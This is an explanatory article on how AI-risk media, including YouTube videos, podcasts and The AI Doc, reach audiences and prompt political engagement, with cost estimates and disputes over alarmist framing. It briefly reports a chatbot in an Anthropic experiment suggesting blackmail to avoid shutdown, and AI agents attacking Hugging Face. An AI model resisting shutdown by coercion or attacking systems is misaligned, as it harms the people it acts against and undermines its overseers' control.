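# How films, podcasts and other public media move audiences from casual exposure to political engagement on technology risk

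## The path from seeing a programme to political action, and how it is measured

Public media are media open to a general audience, such as films, podcasts, online video and news. Campaigners have long used them to warn people about the hazards of new technologies. Since 2025, filmmakers, online creators and advocacy groups have done the same for AI risk, which ranges from job loss and misuse to loss of human control. Their aim is political engagement, meaning acts intended to influence public decisions, such as contacting a legislator, joining a group, protesting, donating or voting on the issue. Psychologists, political scientists and public health researchers have studied most of the steps between seeing or hearing a programme and taking such action, usually one step at a time and mostly on subjects other than AI.

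### From a chance video to a letter

A nurse might be watching cooking clips on her phone when the app plays a ten-minute video about AI risk. This is casual exposure, which means coming across a subject in media chosen for another reason. She keeps watching because the presenter is funny, so exposure turns into attention. By the end she thinks it more likely than before that AI systems will do serious harm in her lifetime, which is a change of belief. She sends the link to her brother (sharing). A few weeks later she writes to the legislator for her district, because the presenter closed with a call to action, a request that viewers do one specific thing. Her letter is participation, and it also counts as constituent contact because she lives in the district.

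If many people go through something similar, the public as a whole may come to rank AI higher among the country's problems. Legislators may then respond with a hearing, a bill or a vote.

The middle steps of this path are easy to confuse because people use "changing minds" to mean several things. Albarracín and Zhou (2025), in *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome*, define a belief as a probability judgment, an attitude as an evaluation and a behaviour as an overt action. The nurse could think an AI disaster likely and still oppose every proposed law, or favour a strict law and never write to anyone. Social psychologists noticed the gap between attitude and behaviour long ago. Leon Festinger quoted a colleague's complaint that researchers kept showing changes in attitude without checking whether behaviour changed too. He at first doubted that studies of behaviour change after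 attitude change could be so scarce, but he found few when he looked.

Efficacy, the belief that one can act and that acting will make a difference, may affect whether people act on their other beliefs. A viewer who finishes a frightening film convinced that nobody will listen has little reason to write to a politician. Behaviour also has causes other than belief. *A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy* (Albarracin, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) brought together meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, and covered both individual causes, such as beliefs, and social and structural ones, such as laws.

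### Why a huge audience can yield few letters

Each step loses people, and the losses multiply:

**people who act = people reached × share of them who attend × share of attenders who change their minds × share of the persuaded who act**

Each share is a conditional probability, the chance that a person who has taken one step will take the next. Campaigners call it a conversion rate. In a hypothetical example, a video reaches 1,000,000 people, 20% of them (200,000) pay attention, 4% of those (8,000) change their minds, and 1% of those (80) write a letter to a legislator. If all 80 letters went to the United States House of Representatives, most of its 435 members would receive no letters.

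The psychologist William McGuire divided the path more finely. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* lists the twelve steps in his model: exposure, attention, interest, comprehension, learning any skill the act requires, yielding to the message, storing it in memory, retrieving it later, deciding, acting, receiving some reward for acting, and making the new position part of oneself. Each step depends on success at all the earlier ones. The source gives no success rates, but if 80% of the people who reached each step completed it, about 7% would complete all twelve.

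The Communication Initiative compares a campaign to a chain that is no stronger than its weakest link. Doubling any one share doubles the total, but the smallest share matters more in two ways. It caps the total, so if only 1% of persuaded people write, a million viewers can never produce more than 10,000 letters, even if they all watch closely and agree. It also has the most room to grow. In the example, raising attention from 20% to 21% adds four letters to the 80, while raising the share who write from 1% to 2% adds another 80. A campaign that spends its whole budget on reach enlarges the audience it already has but does not raise the share who write.

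The formula is a simplification. It leaves out viewers who already worried about AI and needed only an address to write to. It also counts letters that people would have sent anyway. If 30 of the 80 writers had planned to write before the video appeared, the video caused 50 letters. The formula does not handle sharing well either, because sharing brings new people to the start of the path.

The steps can also come in a different order, with participation before belief. A student may go to a meeting about AI because a flatmate is going, enjoy the company, help with a leaflet, and only later work out what she thinks. A survey that began with questions about beliefs would miss how she got there.

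Casual viewers may also take in a programme differently from keen ones. Krugman (1965), writing about advertising, recalled the persuasion researcher Carl Hovland's finding that the order of presentation mattered more for people with little desire to understand the subject. The opening and closing minutes of a video may therefore influence somebody like the nurse more than the careful argument in the middle.

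### What people think about, and what they think

Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. It is separate from their position on the issue, and legislators have reason to care about both. Two voters can rank AI as the country's top problem while one wants a ban and the other wants subsidies, and a voter who firmly supports regulating AI may rank it fifteenth.

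Agenda-setting occurs when the amount of coverage an issue gets affects how important people think it is. Ten news items a week about AI may lead the public to rank the subject as more important, even if the items disagree. Framing occurs when the way an issue is presented affects what people think about it. News outlets can present the same chatbot story as one about a danger to children, a threat to wages or a race with a foreign rival, and each version may lead people to make different demands.

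Even here, the order of the steps is uncertain. Kiousis and McCombs (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength*, found that coverage was associated with higher salience and stronger attitudes. On one of their measures, attitude strength mediated the link between coverage and salience, so people may come to think something important because they already feel strongly about it. Their evidence is correlational, so it cannot establish which came first.

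### What each kind of study can show

The main obstacle in this field is selection, meaning that people who choose a programme already differ from those who do not. Suppose 70% of the people leaving a cinema after an AI documentary want stricter laws, against 40% of the general public. The film may have produced all, some or none of that gap.

A before-and-after survey removes part of the problem. If 66% of the same audience already wanted stricter laws before the film, the change to explain is 4 points, not 30. But the survey still covers only people who bought a ticket, and it has no comparison group. If the second questionnaire arrives a week later, the answers also reflect any AI news from that week, and viewers who disliked the film may not return it.

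Survey experiments deal with this by random assignment. Researchers show the video to a random half of the people they recruit and something unrelated to the other half, then ask both groups the same questions. Because chance formed the groups, researchers can attribute a later difference between them to the video, within a known margin of error. The usual error is that participants guess the purpose and give the answers they think the researcher wants. The setting is also artificial, since respondents are often paid to watch material they would have skipped at home, and they usually report what they intend to do. The study therefore measures persuasion among attentive viewers, and it is a mistake to apply that rate to everyone whose phone displayed the video.

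A field experiment uses random assignment in everyday life. Organisers might draw 10,000 households by lot and send each a free link to a film, then compare them with 10,000 households that got no link. If 10% of the invited households watch and the film shifts those viewers' opinions by 5 points, the average shift across the invited group is only half a point. Detecting an effect one-tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many people. Researchers should still compare everyone invited with everyone not invited, because households choose whether to watch, and comparing only the viewers with the uninvited households would reintroduce selection bias. They can then divide the half-point by the 10% who watched to recover the 5-point effect on viewers, provided that the invitation itself changed nobody's opinion and that invited households did not share the film with uninvited ones.

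Researchers often cannot assign screenings at random because filmmakers choose their own venues, so they compare places that had a screening with places that did not. The usual error is again selection, because organisers book halls in towns where they expect an audience. Comparing changes instead of levels helps, but only if both sets of towns would have moved in parallel without the film. If letters to legislators rise from 20 to 50 in screening towns and from 10 to 25 elsewhere, the screening towns gain 15 more letters, but both totals grow to 2.5 times their starting level. The film therefore appears to have had an effect if the change is measured in letters, but not if it is measured in proportion.

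In a time series, researchers track one measure, such as searches, news items or letters, across many dates and check whether it shifts when a film is released. This can show that something changed and when, but it is weak evidence of why, because other events happen at the same time and distributors like to release a film when its subject is already in the news.

Baseline data on public opinion about AI are limited. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed opinion research, chiefly from North America and Europe, and found a lack of high-quality studies that repeat the same questions over time. They also warned that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing. Their review drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the public opinion questions in it dealt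 with what people know or believe about AI, and far fewer with feelings or behaviour, so researchers have measured belief much more often than the later steps towards political action.

Evaluators disagree about whether proof of cause is worth this trouble. The Harvard Family Research Project described two camps in a review of how communication campaigns are evaluated. One wants rigorous methods and a definite answer on whether the campaign caused its intended effects. The other wants practical findings that organisers can use while the campaign is still running. The second camp has a fair point, since fast, rough numbers can be enough to fix a bad trailer, but such numbers cannot support a claim that a film changed public opinion or the law.

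### Forced viewers and willing viewers

Random assignment has its own drawback, because people ordinarily choose what to watch. An experiment that makes everyone watch a programme estimates its average effect across those who would have chosen it and those who would have avoided it, and the two groups may react quite differently.

The political scientists Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson accounted for viewers' choice of programme in their experiments on partisan television news. Some participants watched a programme assigned at random, while others had a remote control and could switch between a handful of channels. In a second design, borrowed from medical trials, participants first said what they would prefer to watch and were then assigned a programme at random. Arceneaux and Johnson found that choice weakened the effects of partisan news but did not eliminate them, and that the news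 tended to have more effect on people who would rather have watched entertainment.

The remote control design showed that choice mattered but could not isolate the effect on people who chose the news, and the second design relied on participants' reports of what they would have chosen. *Persuading the Enemy* (De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues, 2019) combined the two. The researchers asked 7,298 Americans whether they would pick Fox News, which leans right, MSNBC, which leans left, or the Food Network. After unrelated questions and distraction tasks, they randomly assigned each person to read either a randomly selected article or whichever article the person preferred. The Fox article opposed legalising marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the two were otherwise nearly identical. The researchers measured the effect with ten questions on drug policy, combined into a scale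 that can be read as running from 0 to 100.

Among people free to choose what they read, Fox readers and MSNBC readers ended up 16 points apart. Someone who simply surveyed the two audiences would have found that gap and might have attributed all of it to the articles. The effects were much smaller when people were assigned an article. Reading Fox instead of MSNBC moved people who preferred entertainment by 4 points, people who preferred Fox by 3.5, and people who preferred MSNBC by 1.8, a shift too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimated that giving each partisan audience the other side's article would have closed about a third of the gap.

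The 4 points are the difference between the effects of two opposing articles, but a campaigner usually wants to know what a programme does compared with no programme. Compared with the food article, the estimated shift among entertainment-seekers was about 1 point for Fox and 3 for MSNBC. A 3-point shift on a scale also can't go straight into the formula as 3% of people changing their minds, because it could come from many people moving slightly or a few moving a long way.

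The free-choice condition made it possible to check whether respondents chose the source they had earlier said they preferred, which earlier designs could not do. Between 81% and 84% did, a high share, but the others could still affect the result. If people who say they prefer entertainment differed by as little as 2 points, on average, from those who actually choose it, the 4-point effect could be zero. Allowing for sampling error, a 1-point difference would be enough. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues cautiously concluded that their findings survive reasonable but not large departures from the assumption that the two groups are alike. This leaves little room for error, though they found largely similar patterns on three other policy topics.

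The viewers most open to persuasion in these experiments were those who would rather have watched something else, which is awkward for AI-risk media because outside the laboratory they can. When De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues tried offering several entertainment articles instead of one, so many people chose entertainment that keeping the extra options would have required a far larger and more expensive sample. The nurse who watches cooking clips may be easier to persuade than somebody who buys a ticket to an AI documentary, but she is also much more likely to swipe away a video about AI risk in the first few seconds.

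## How films, podcasts and videos about AI risk get attention, and what it costs

To reach somebody like the nurse with the cooking clips, the makers of AI-risk media can build the subject into something she already enjoys, hope that YouTube recommends their video to her, get a guest onto a podcast she trusts, or pay a presenter she follows. Prices differ widely, and producers report their audiences in different units, from hours watched to the number of people who could watch.

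### Politics inside entertainment

The political scientist Matthew Baum gave the best-known account of how politics reaches people who avoid the news. His paper *Sex, Lies, and War* (2002) explains how Americans with little interest in politics came to follow foreign crises. Such people will not sit through a newscast about a distant war, but they may watch talk shows and celebrity magazine programmes, known as soft news. These programmes cover some wars as stories of danger and grieving families, so viewers who came for the drama pick up the politics with almost no extra effort. However, soft news producers choose only subjects that work as drama, which include hostage crises but usually not trade treaties.

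This kind of awareness may come with little knowledge. In *Any Good News in Soft News?* (2003), Markus Prior, another political scientist, found little evidence that preferring soft news made people better informed about politics.

Long interview podcasts now play much the same role for AI. Steven Bartlett's show, The Diary Of A CEO, deals mostly with business, health and psychology. In its June episode, *Godfather of AI* (2025), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spent an hour and a half warning about AI. Another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, did the same in September in *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025). Three more such interviews followed within three weeks. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the campaign group Center for Humane Technology, appeared in *AI Expert* (2025) on 27 November, and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio appeared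 in December, in *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) and *Creator of AI* (2025).

Regular listeners already trust Bartlett enough to spend two hours on an episode, and they presumably extend some of that trust to guests they have never heard of. Outsiders can't easily tell how many people heard these warnings, because public view counts leave out everyone who listens through an audio app.

A host can also raise AI risk without an expert guest. Joe Rogan told the comedian Sam Morril on his podcast that "we're in trouble" over AI, according to RadarOnline's *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* (2026). People who listened to that episode for the comedy also heard about AI risk.

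Netflix viewers may also come across AI risk by accident. On 12 October 2026, Netflix released *AI Gone Wild*, a 27-minute film about how, in July, software agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents’ Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack* (Pozirekides, 2026) lists the film as the fourth part of a series on recent news stories. The series began with the murder case of Alex Murdaugh, so somebody who follows it for true crime may end up watching a film about AI.

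### What YouTube chooses to recommend

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, started making long YouTube videos about AI in 2025. The first retold AI 2027, a scenario in which, within a few years, companies build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The team expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the video had 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time, at a cost of about $160,000 including staff time. The second video was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself MechaHitler. It cost about $174,000 and drew 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours of watch time.

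The organisation promoted the AI 2027 video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, too few to account for its 8.9 million views. Only about 4% of the video's traffic came from outside YouTube, and for the MechaHitler video the share was 1.1%. The rest came from within YouTube, through recommendations, searches and subscriptions.

YouTube fills each person's home page partly by predicting which videos that person will click on and keep watching. If a video does well with the people who see it early, YouTube shows it to more people, and if it does badly, YouTube soon stops showing it. A slightly more appealing video can therefore reach a much larger audience. The creator who wrote *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* claimed, in the discussion below the piece, that YouTube gives a video that is 10% better far more than 10% extra promotion.

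The 80,000 Hours team worked on that assumption. In the days and weeks after each launch, staff used a YouTube feature to show competing titles and thumbnails to different viewers, and called this testing crucial. The share of people who clicked on AI 2027 rose over time. The team took this as a sign that YouTube was finding viewers who liked the video more than the first arrivals, many of whom had come from the newsletter. Better thumbnails could also explain part of the rise.

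The subject itself helped. A BBC World Service video about the same scenario did unusually well for the BBC, and a smaller creator's version did 8.1 times as well as her average video. A celebrity's recommendation seems to have mattered less. Hank Green, an author and science presenter with a large YouTube audience, told his followers to watch the MechaHitler video twice so that YouTube would show it to everyone. 80,000 Hours saw no clear jump in views afterwards, although many commenters said they had subscribed because of him.

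### Paying for an established audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has run its own channel and paid for time on other people's. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on its own channel drew a total of just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and a sponsored episode of Green's programme SciShow drew 1.8 million.

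Without the fees, those counts can't show which approach was cheaper per viewer. They are also weak evidence of how persuasive the AI material was, because the sponsor is paying for the large audience that an established channel attracts on most subjects.

Presenters do not necessarily agree with their sponsors. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill us, though he took the opposing view seriously. Viewers who trust Green may come away from his other videos less worried about AI than ControlAI wants.

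Another approach is to pay creators in advance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media accelerator. Its application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month, enough for seven or eight videos a year on the scale of AI 2027. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, took on about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they posted in that time dealt with AI's effects on society. One came from BookTok, where TikTok users discuss novels.

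### People who choose something else

Casual exposure to news used to happen partly because nothing else was on. In *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007), Prior argued that when a few American networks all showed the news at the same hour, many people who would have preferred a comedy watched the news anyway. Cable television, and later the internet, gave them an alternative. Entertainment fans stopped watching the news, learned less about politics and became less likely to vote, while people who liked news watched more of it. The gap between the two groups widened even though their tastes had not changed.

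Prior wrote about television news, but his argument applies more strongly to phones, where something else to watch is one swipe away. YouTube can recommend a video about AI to a cooking fan who would never have searched for one. It will stop doing so if she and people like her don't click, so the least interested people get the fewest further chances to see such videos.

View totals don't show how much audiences overlap, because they count viewings and not people. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* reports an impression, from conversations with people who watch AI safety videos on YouTube, that they tend to subscribe to all the main channels. If so, the 11.6 million views of the two 80,000 Hours videos came from considerably fewer people than that, and a new channel on the same subject may mostly reach people who already watch the existing ones. 80,000 Hours says it lacks good data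 on who is watching.

Creators with different audiences may reach some of the people whom specialist channels miss. Janet Oganah, one of the Frame fellows, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her TikTok audience are women, with many viewers in East Africa and the African diaspora. She covers AI mainly through work and jobs. That may interest people in AI risk more effectively than talking about extinction, if the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, is right. It found that people rank existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of human power) lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships.

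### The AI Doc, from Sundance to Netflix

Going to the cinema takes more commitment than watching YouTube, since people have to leave the house, buy a ticket and give up an evening. In 2026, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, tested whether people would do that for a film about AI risk. Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews people who fear AI, people who welcome it and the heads of several AI companies. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival on 27 January, and Focus Features released it in American cinemas on 27 March.

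*The AI Doc* (2026) took $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend, according to The Numbers. Takings fell 61% on the second weekend, and the total after two weeks was $1,271,825. If tickets cost $12 on average, about 106,000 people saw the film in those two weeks, and the average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend. By contrast, the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube.

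The film then became available to watch at home. It went on sale as a premium digital rental on 14 April and reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May, according to When To Stream's *THE AI DOC Gets Peacock Streaming Premiere Date* (2026). Moore (2026), in *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’ Sets September Netflix Release*, reported that Netflix would carry it in the United States for ten months from 15 September. On the day it arrived on Netflix, Harris's organisation, the Center for Humane Technology, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that hundreds of millions of people could now conveniently see the film, and asked supporters to share it and host screenings. That figure covers everyone with access, whether or not they watched. Some of the organisation's own readers had no access, including one in Australia who complained that the links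 did not work there.

Netflix publishes viewing figures every six months, and its latest report ends in June 2026, before the film arrived. When the film's figures do appear, they won't be directly comparable with YouTube's. What's on Netflix's *World Animation Day* (2026) explains that Netflix calculates views by dividing the total hours watched by the running time, so four people who each watch a quarter of a film count as one view, while YouTube would count four. People watched 29% of the AI 2027 video on average, so its 8.9 million views would be about 2.6 million by Netflix's method. Popular documentaries on Netflix get far more. TheWrap's *‘The Crash’ Erupts on Netflix With 27.6 Million Views* reports that *The Crash* reached that total in a single week in May.

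### The price of a minute of attention

Marcus Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to put such programmes on one scale. He helps to allocate grants for Manifund, a platform that funds AI safety projects, and he wanted a number that would let donors compare one creator with another. He started from the viewer-minute, which is one person watching for one minute, and multiplied by three weights:

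**quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message**

Dividing the result by the cost gives quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

The audience weight is 1 for a person drawn at random from the world's population and rises with the audience's influence or resources. Abramovitch expected most values to lie between 1 and 10, though he said an audience of only the American president might deserve a billion. Fidelity covers how important the ideas are and how well they come across. It is measured against the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. An evaluator who values one minute of Miles as much as two minutes of another video would score that video 0.5. The message weight runs from −1 to 1, depending on how far the evaluator agrees with the message.

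80,000 Hours has watch data for the AI 2027 video, so we don't need to estimate its length or the share watched. The 1.4 million hours watched equal 84 million viewer-minutes, or about nine minutes per view. At a cost of $160,000, that is 525 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weights. (The team gave Abramovitch an earlier cost estimate of $126,000, which would raise the figure to 667.) On the same assumption about ticket prices, the cinema audience for *The AI Doc* accounted for about 11 million viewer-minutes, even if everyone stayed to the end.

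Abramovitch calculated how much attention a dollar would buy in other ways, excluding production costs. The table shows his benchmarks alongside figures for the two 80,000 Hours videos.

| What the money pays for | Viewer-minutes per dollar, unweighted |
|---|---|
| AI 2027 video, with 8.9 million views | 525 |
| MechaHitler video, with 2.7 million views | 144 |
| AI 2027 video, if it had drawn only 50,000 views | 3 |
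| Paying people the global average wage to watch | 10 |
| Advertising on YouTube | 8 |
| A 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 8 |

The team expected the AI 2027 video to get at most 50,000 views, but it needed about 136,000 to be as good a buy as YouTube advertisements. Almost all of its apparent value for money therefore came from YouTube continuing to recommend it, which nobody could count on when the money was spent. Donors who look only at famous successes will overestimate what the next $160,000 is likely to buy. The MechaHitler video is evidence that the first success wasn't pure luck, but two videos are a very small sample.

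### Objections to counting minutes

Small changes to the weights given to each audience can rearrange the whole ranking. By Abramovitch's rough estimates, Miles's videos cost about $1 million over ten years and produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes, or 32 per dollar. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12 because several people had told him they worked in AI safety partly thanks to those videos. That weight alone raises the figure to about 380 weighted viewer-minutes per dollar. He gave the audience of Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, a weight of 4.

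A creator whose channels had scored badly objected in the comments and later made his case more fully in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. He argued that people name Miles first because Miles started early and shows his face on screen. He also doubted that his YouTube videos were worth so much less than Miles's, since his second most popular one was an interview with Miles.

Some of the creator's complaints were about plain errors. Abramovitch had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel, and the podcast had closer to 1 million. Correcting the figures for the creator's own short clips raised their score from 18 to 389 minutes per dollar. The creator had an interest in the result, but a ranking that changes this much after one correction is not ready to guide donations. Abramovitch himself wrote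 that the post should not cause large shifts in funding.

Podcasts were a further problem because, where Abramovitch had no data, he assumed that viewers watched 33% of a programme. The creator reported that his most popular podcasts averaged 12%, against about 40% for a good 12-minute video. For a two-hour episode, 12% is 14 minutes per view, while 33% is 40 minutes. Abramovitch also made an error in the other direction by counting only YouTube, which left out audio listeners. The host of Cognitive Revolution, a podcast on his list, told him that these listeners were more engaged.

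Paid promotion can also inflate views. The creator suggested checking the ratio of likes to views, since an unpromoted video with 20,000 views would normally get far more than 50 likes. If a podcast bought its audience, he argued, its cost per minute is roughly the price of YouTube advertising and doesn't measure its appeal.

Even perfect data would not settle whether every minute of viewing matters equally. Michael Dickens, a reader, thought that the hundredth minute a person watches probably matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that long formats are more likely to make people act, and asked when anybody had last done something because of a clip of under a minute. Neither offered evidence, and both could be right, because a two-hour interview may affect viewers more than a short clip without affecting them a hundred times as much.

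Minutes also measure only the early part of the path, which is how many people a video reached and how much attention they gave it. Someone who watches nine minutes and then does nothing counts as much as someone who watches the same nine minutes and spends the next year campaigning. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* proposed replacing minutes with the number of successful calls to action per view, because a small channel had prompted more emails to legislators than a far more popular one. It also acknowledged that this measure might be short-sighted, since a video can take years to lead someone to change careers.

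80,000 Hours has similar doubts about its own numbers. It estimates that an hour of video is worth between a three-hundredth and a third of an hour spent reading its website. When a reader from an animal welfare group asked what the videos were meant to achieve, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact it was having.

### The pull towards alarm

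Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the creators in Berkeley how he had rescued a failing video. The video was about an experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz found another detail deep in Anthropic's research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". The video later reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

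This is one man's account of one video, and he did not show the two titles to random halves of an audience, so timing or luck may explain some of the result. Still, a creator who repeatedly tests titles and keeps the one that gets the most clicks may drift towards alarm without intending to. Spartz does not seem to have invented anything, since the word "murder" had a basis in the paper, but the most shocking detail in a long document may not give viewers a fair idea of the rest.

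80,000 Hours found that alarming, attention-grabbing phrases such as "dark reign" did not necessarily do better in titles. Many creators also avoid words like "kill" because they believe YouTube demotes videos containing them. The evidence for this is mixed. The MechaHitler video did not appear on one of YouTube's promotional lists despite having enough votes, but millions of people still watched it.

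Viewers accused the makers of both 80,000 Hours videos of fear-mongering, although 97.3% of those who rated AI 2027 liked it. Matt Reardon also complained that the AI 2027 video did not make an argument. This is a drawback of telling a story, because a scenario can hold people's attention for half an hour without giving them a reason to think it will happen.

The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt criticised *The AI Doc* at greater length in Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, arguing that the film only looks balanced. Roher puts well-known computer scientists beside people who predict extinction, does not challenge either, and leaves out the more extreme things some of them have said elsewhere, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The film presents Harris as a figure in the middle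 but does not mention that his organisation has received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute for work that included messaging on existential risk. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about that omission is fair.

She also accused the film of passing on three falsehoods, and they are not equally strong examples.

One dispute concerns the blackmail experiment. In the film, Roher asks whether anybody taught the model to do it, and Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the non-profit Palisade Research, answers that it "learned to do that on its own". Weiss-Blatt replied that the researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and gone through hundreds of prompts before they got the result. Both can be true, because researchers can build a situation that pushes a model towards blackmail without training it to do so. But a viewer who hears only Ladish's answer will probably think the behaviour was more spontaneous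 than it was.

Another is the claim by Connor Leahy, who is associated with ControlAI, that there is more regulation on selling a sandwich than on AI. Weiss-Blatt pointed out that consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and competition laws already apply to AI, which refutes the claim about AI in general. But most of these laws govern how companies use AI, and she herself describes Leahy's claim as being about AI development, where it is harder to dismiss.

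The last charge concerns the journalist Karen Hao, a critic of the industry who is not known for predicting extinction. She warns in the film that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt noted that Hao had to correct a water figure in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500, and that data centres in Arizona's Maricopa County used 905 million gallons in a year while golf courses used 29 billion. These countywide totals put the data centres' water use in perspective, but they don't rule out a shortage in one town.

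The wider dispute is about how much evidence supports the fear. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. It cited no survey, however, and Hinton and Bengio are prominent exceptions. Critics with a stake in the industry have gone further. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI linked heated language to a petrol bomb attack on the home of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

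Defenders of the style mostly argue that it is sincere. Ladish said that technical terms mean nothing to people outside the field, and that strangers in bars and airports start listening when he tells them he thinks we might all die. If that is his honest opinion, softening it would also mislead them. Green pointed to the variety of unsponsored interviews on his channel, which include critics of AI hype as well as a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Roher and Tyrell don't pretend to be detached. In *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, Silverstein (2026) contrasted Altman's ease about raising a child in a world with AI with the unease of the two directors, who were both expecting children. None of these replies addresses the factual complaints, since a sincere or personal film can still get the blackmail experiment wrong.

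*AI Gone Wild* depicts a real attack, but its production team had to decide how the agents should sound. The team based the agents' conversations on a report by METR, a research group that investigated the attack, and used AI tools to generate the voices. Steve Yaccino, who ran the production, told Pozirekides that the agents had used exclamation marks and words of awe and surprise, and that his team wanted the voices to capture this. The team experimented and kept the versions it liked best. Any fear or excitement that viewers hear in the voices is therefore partly the team's choice, though the words may be accurate.

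## What one exposure does to beliefs about AI risk

A message about AI can change how likely people think a disaster is, how worried they feel, which laws they support or how high they rank the issue, and any of these can change without the others. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters run by the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction possible but did not put AI in their top two.

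Researchers have run several experiments on how a single message about AI affects people within minutes of seeing it. Nearly all used text, and they measured people's priorities far less often than their beliefs about what AI will do.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics have long objected that warnings about extinction distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

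Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. They randomly assigned participants to read either no headlines or five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

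The existential headlines had a modest effect on beliefs about existential risk. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

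Ratings of immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms. In the second, readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was the only result that favours the critics, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment repeated the question and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so this result is consistent with a slight fall but not with one as large as 0.42. Participants in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

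This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss present harms. But participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate one highly without lowering another. Many critics are worried about limited resources, such as research money and regulators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions, funding and regulation. Hoes was similarly careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the side of those who fear extinction, went further and called the distraction claim untrue, which the experiments can't establish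 for institutions.

The institutional version also has weaknesses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down one form of it, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which then distract from present harms. The first step may reverse cause and effect, since ChatGPT could have drawn in the investment and the rapid development could then have caused the fear. Nor do hype and investment automatically distract from present harms. The paper takes more seriously the possibility that technology executives distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, though it questions whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent. Surveys of the public can't settle these questions. Researchers would need to compare grants, hearings and regulators' workloads before and after the warnings became common.

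### Beliefs move further than support for regulation

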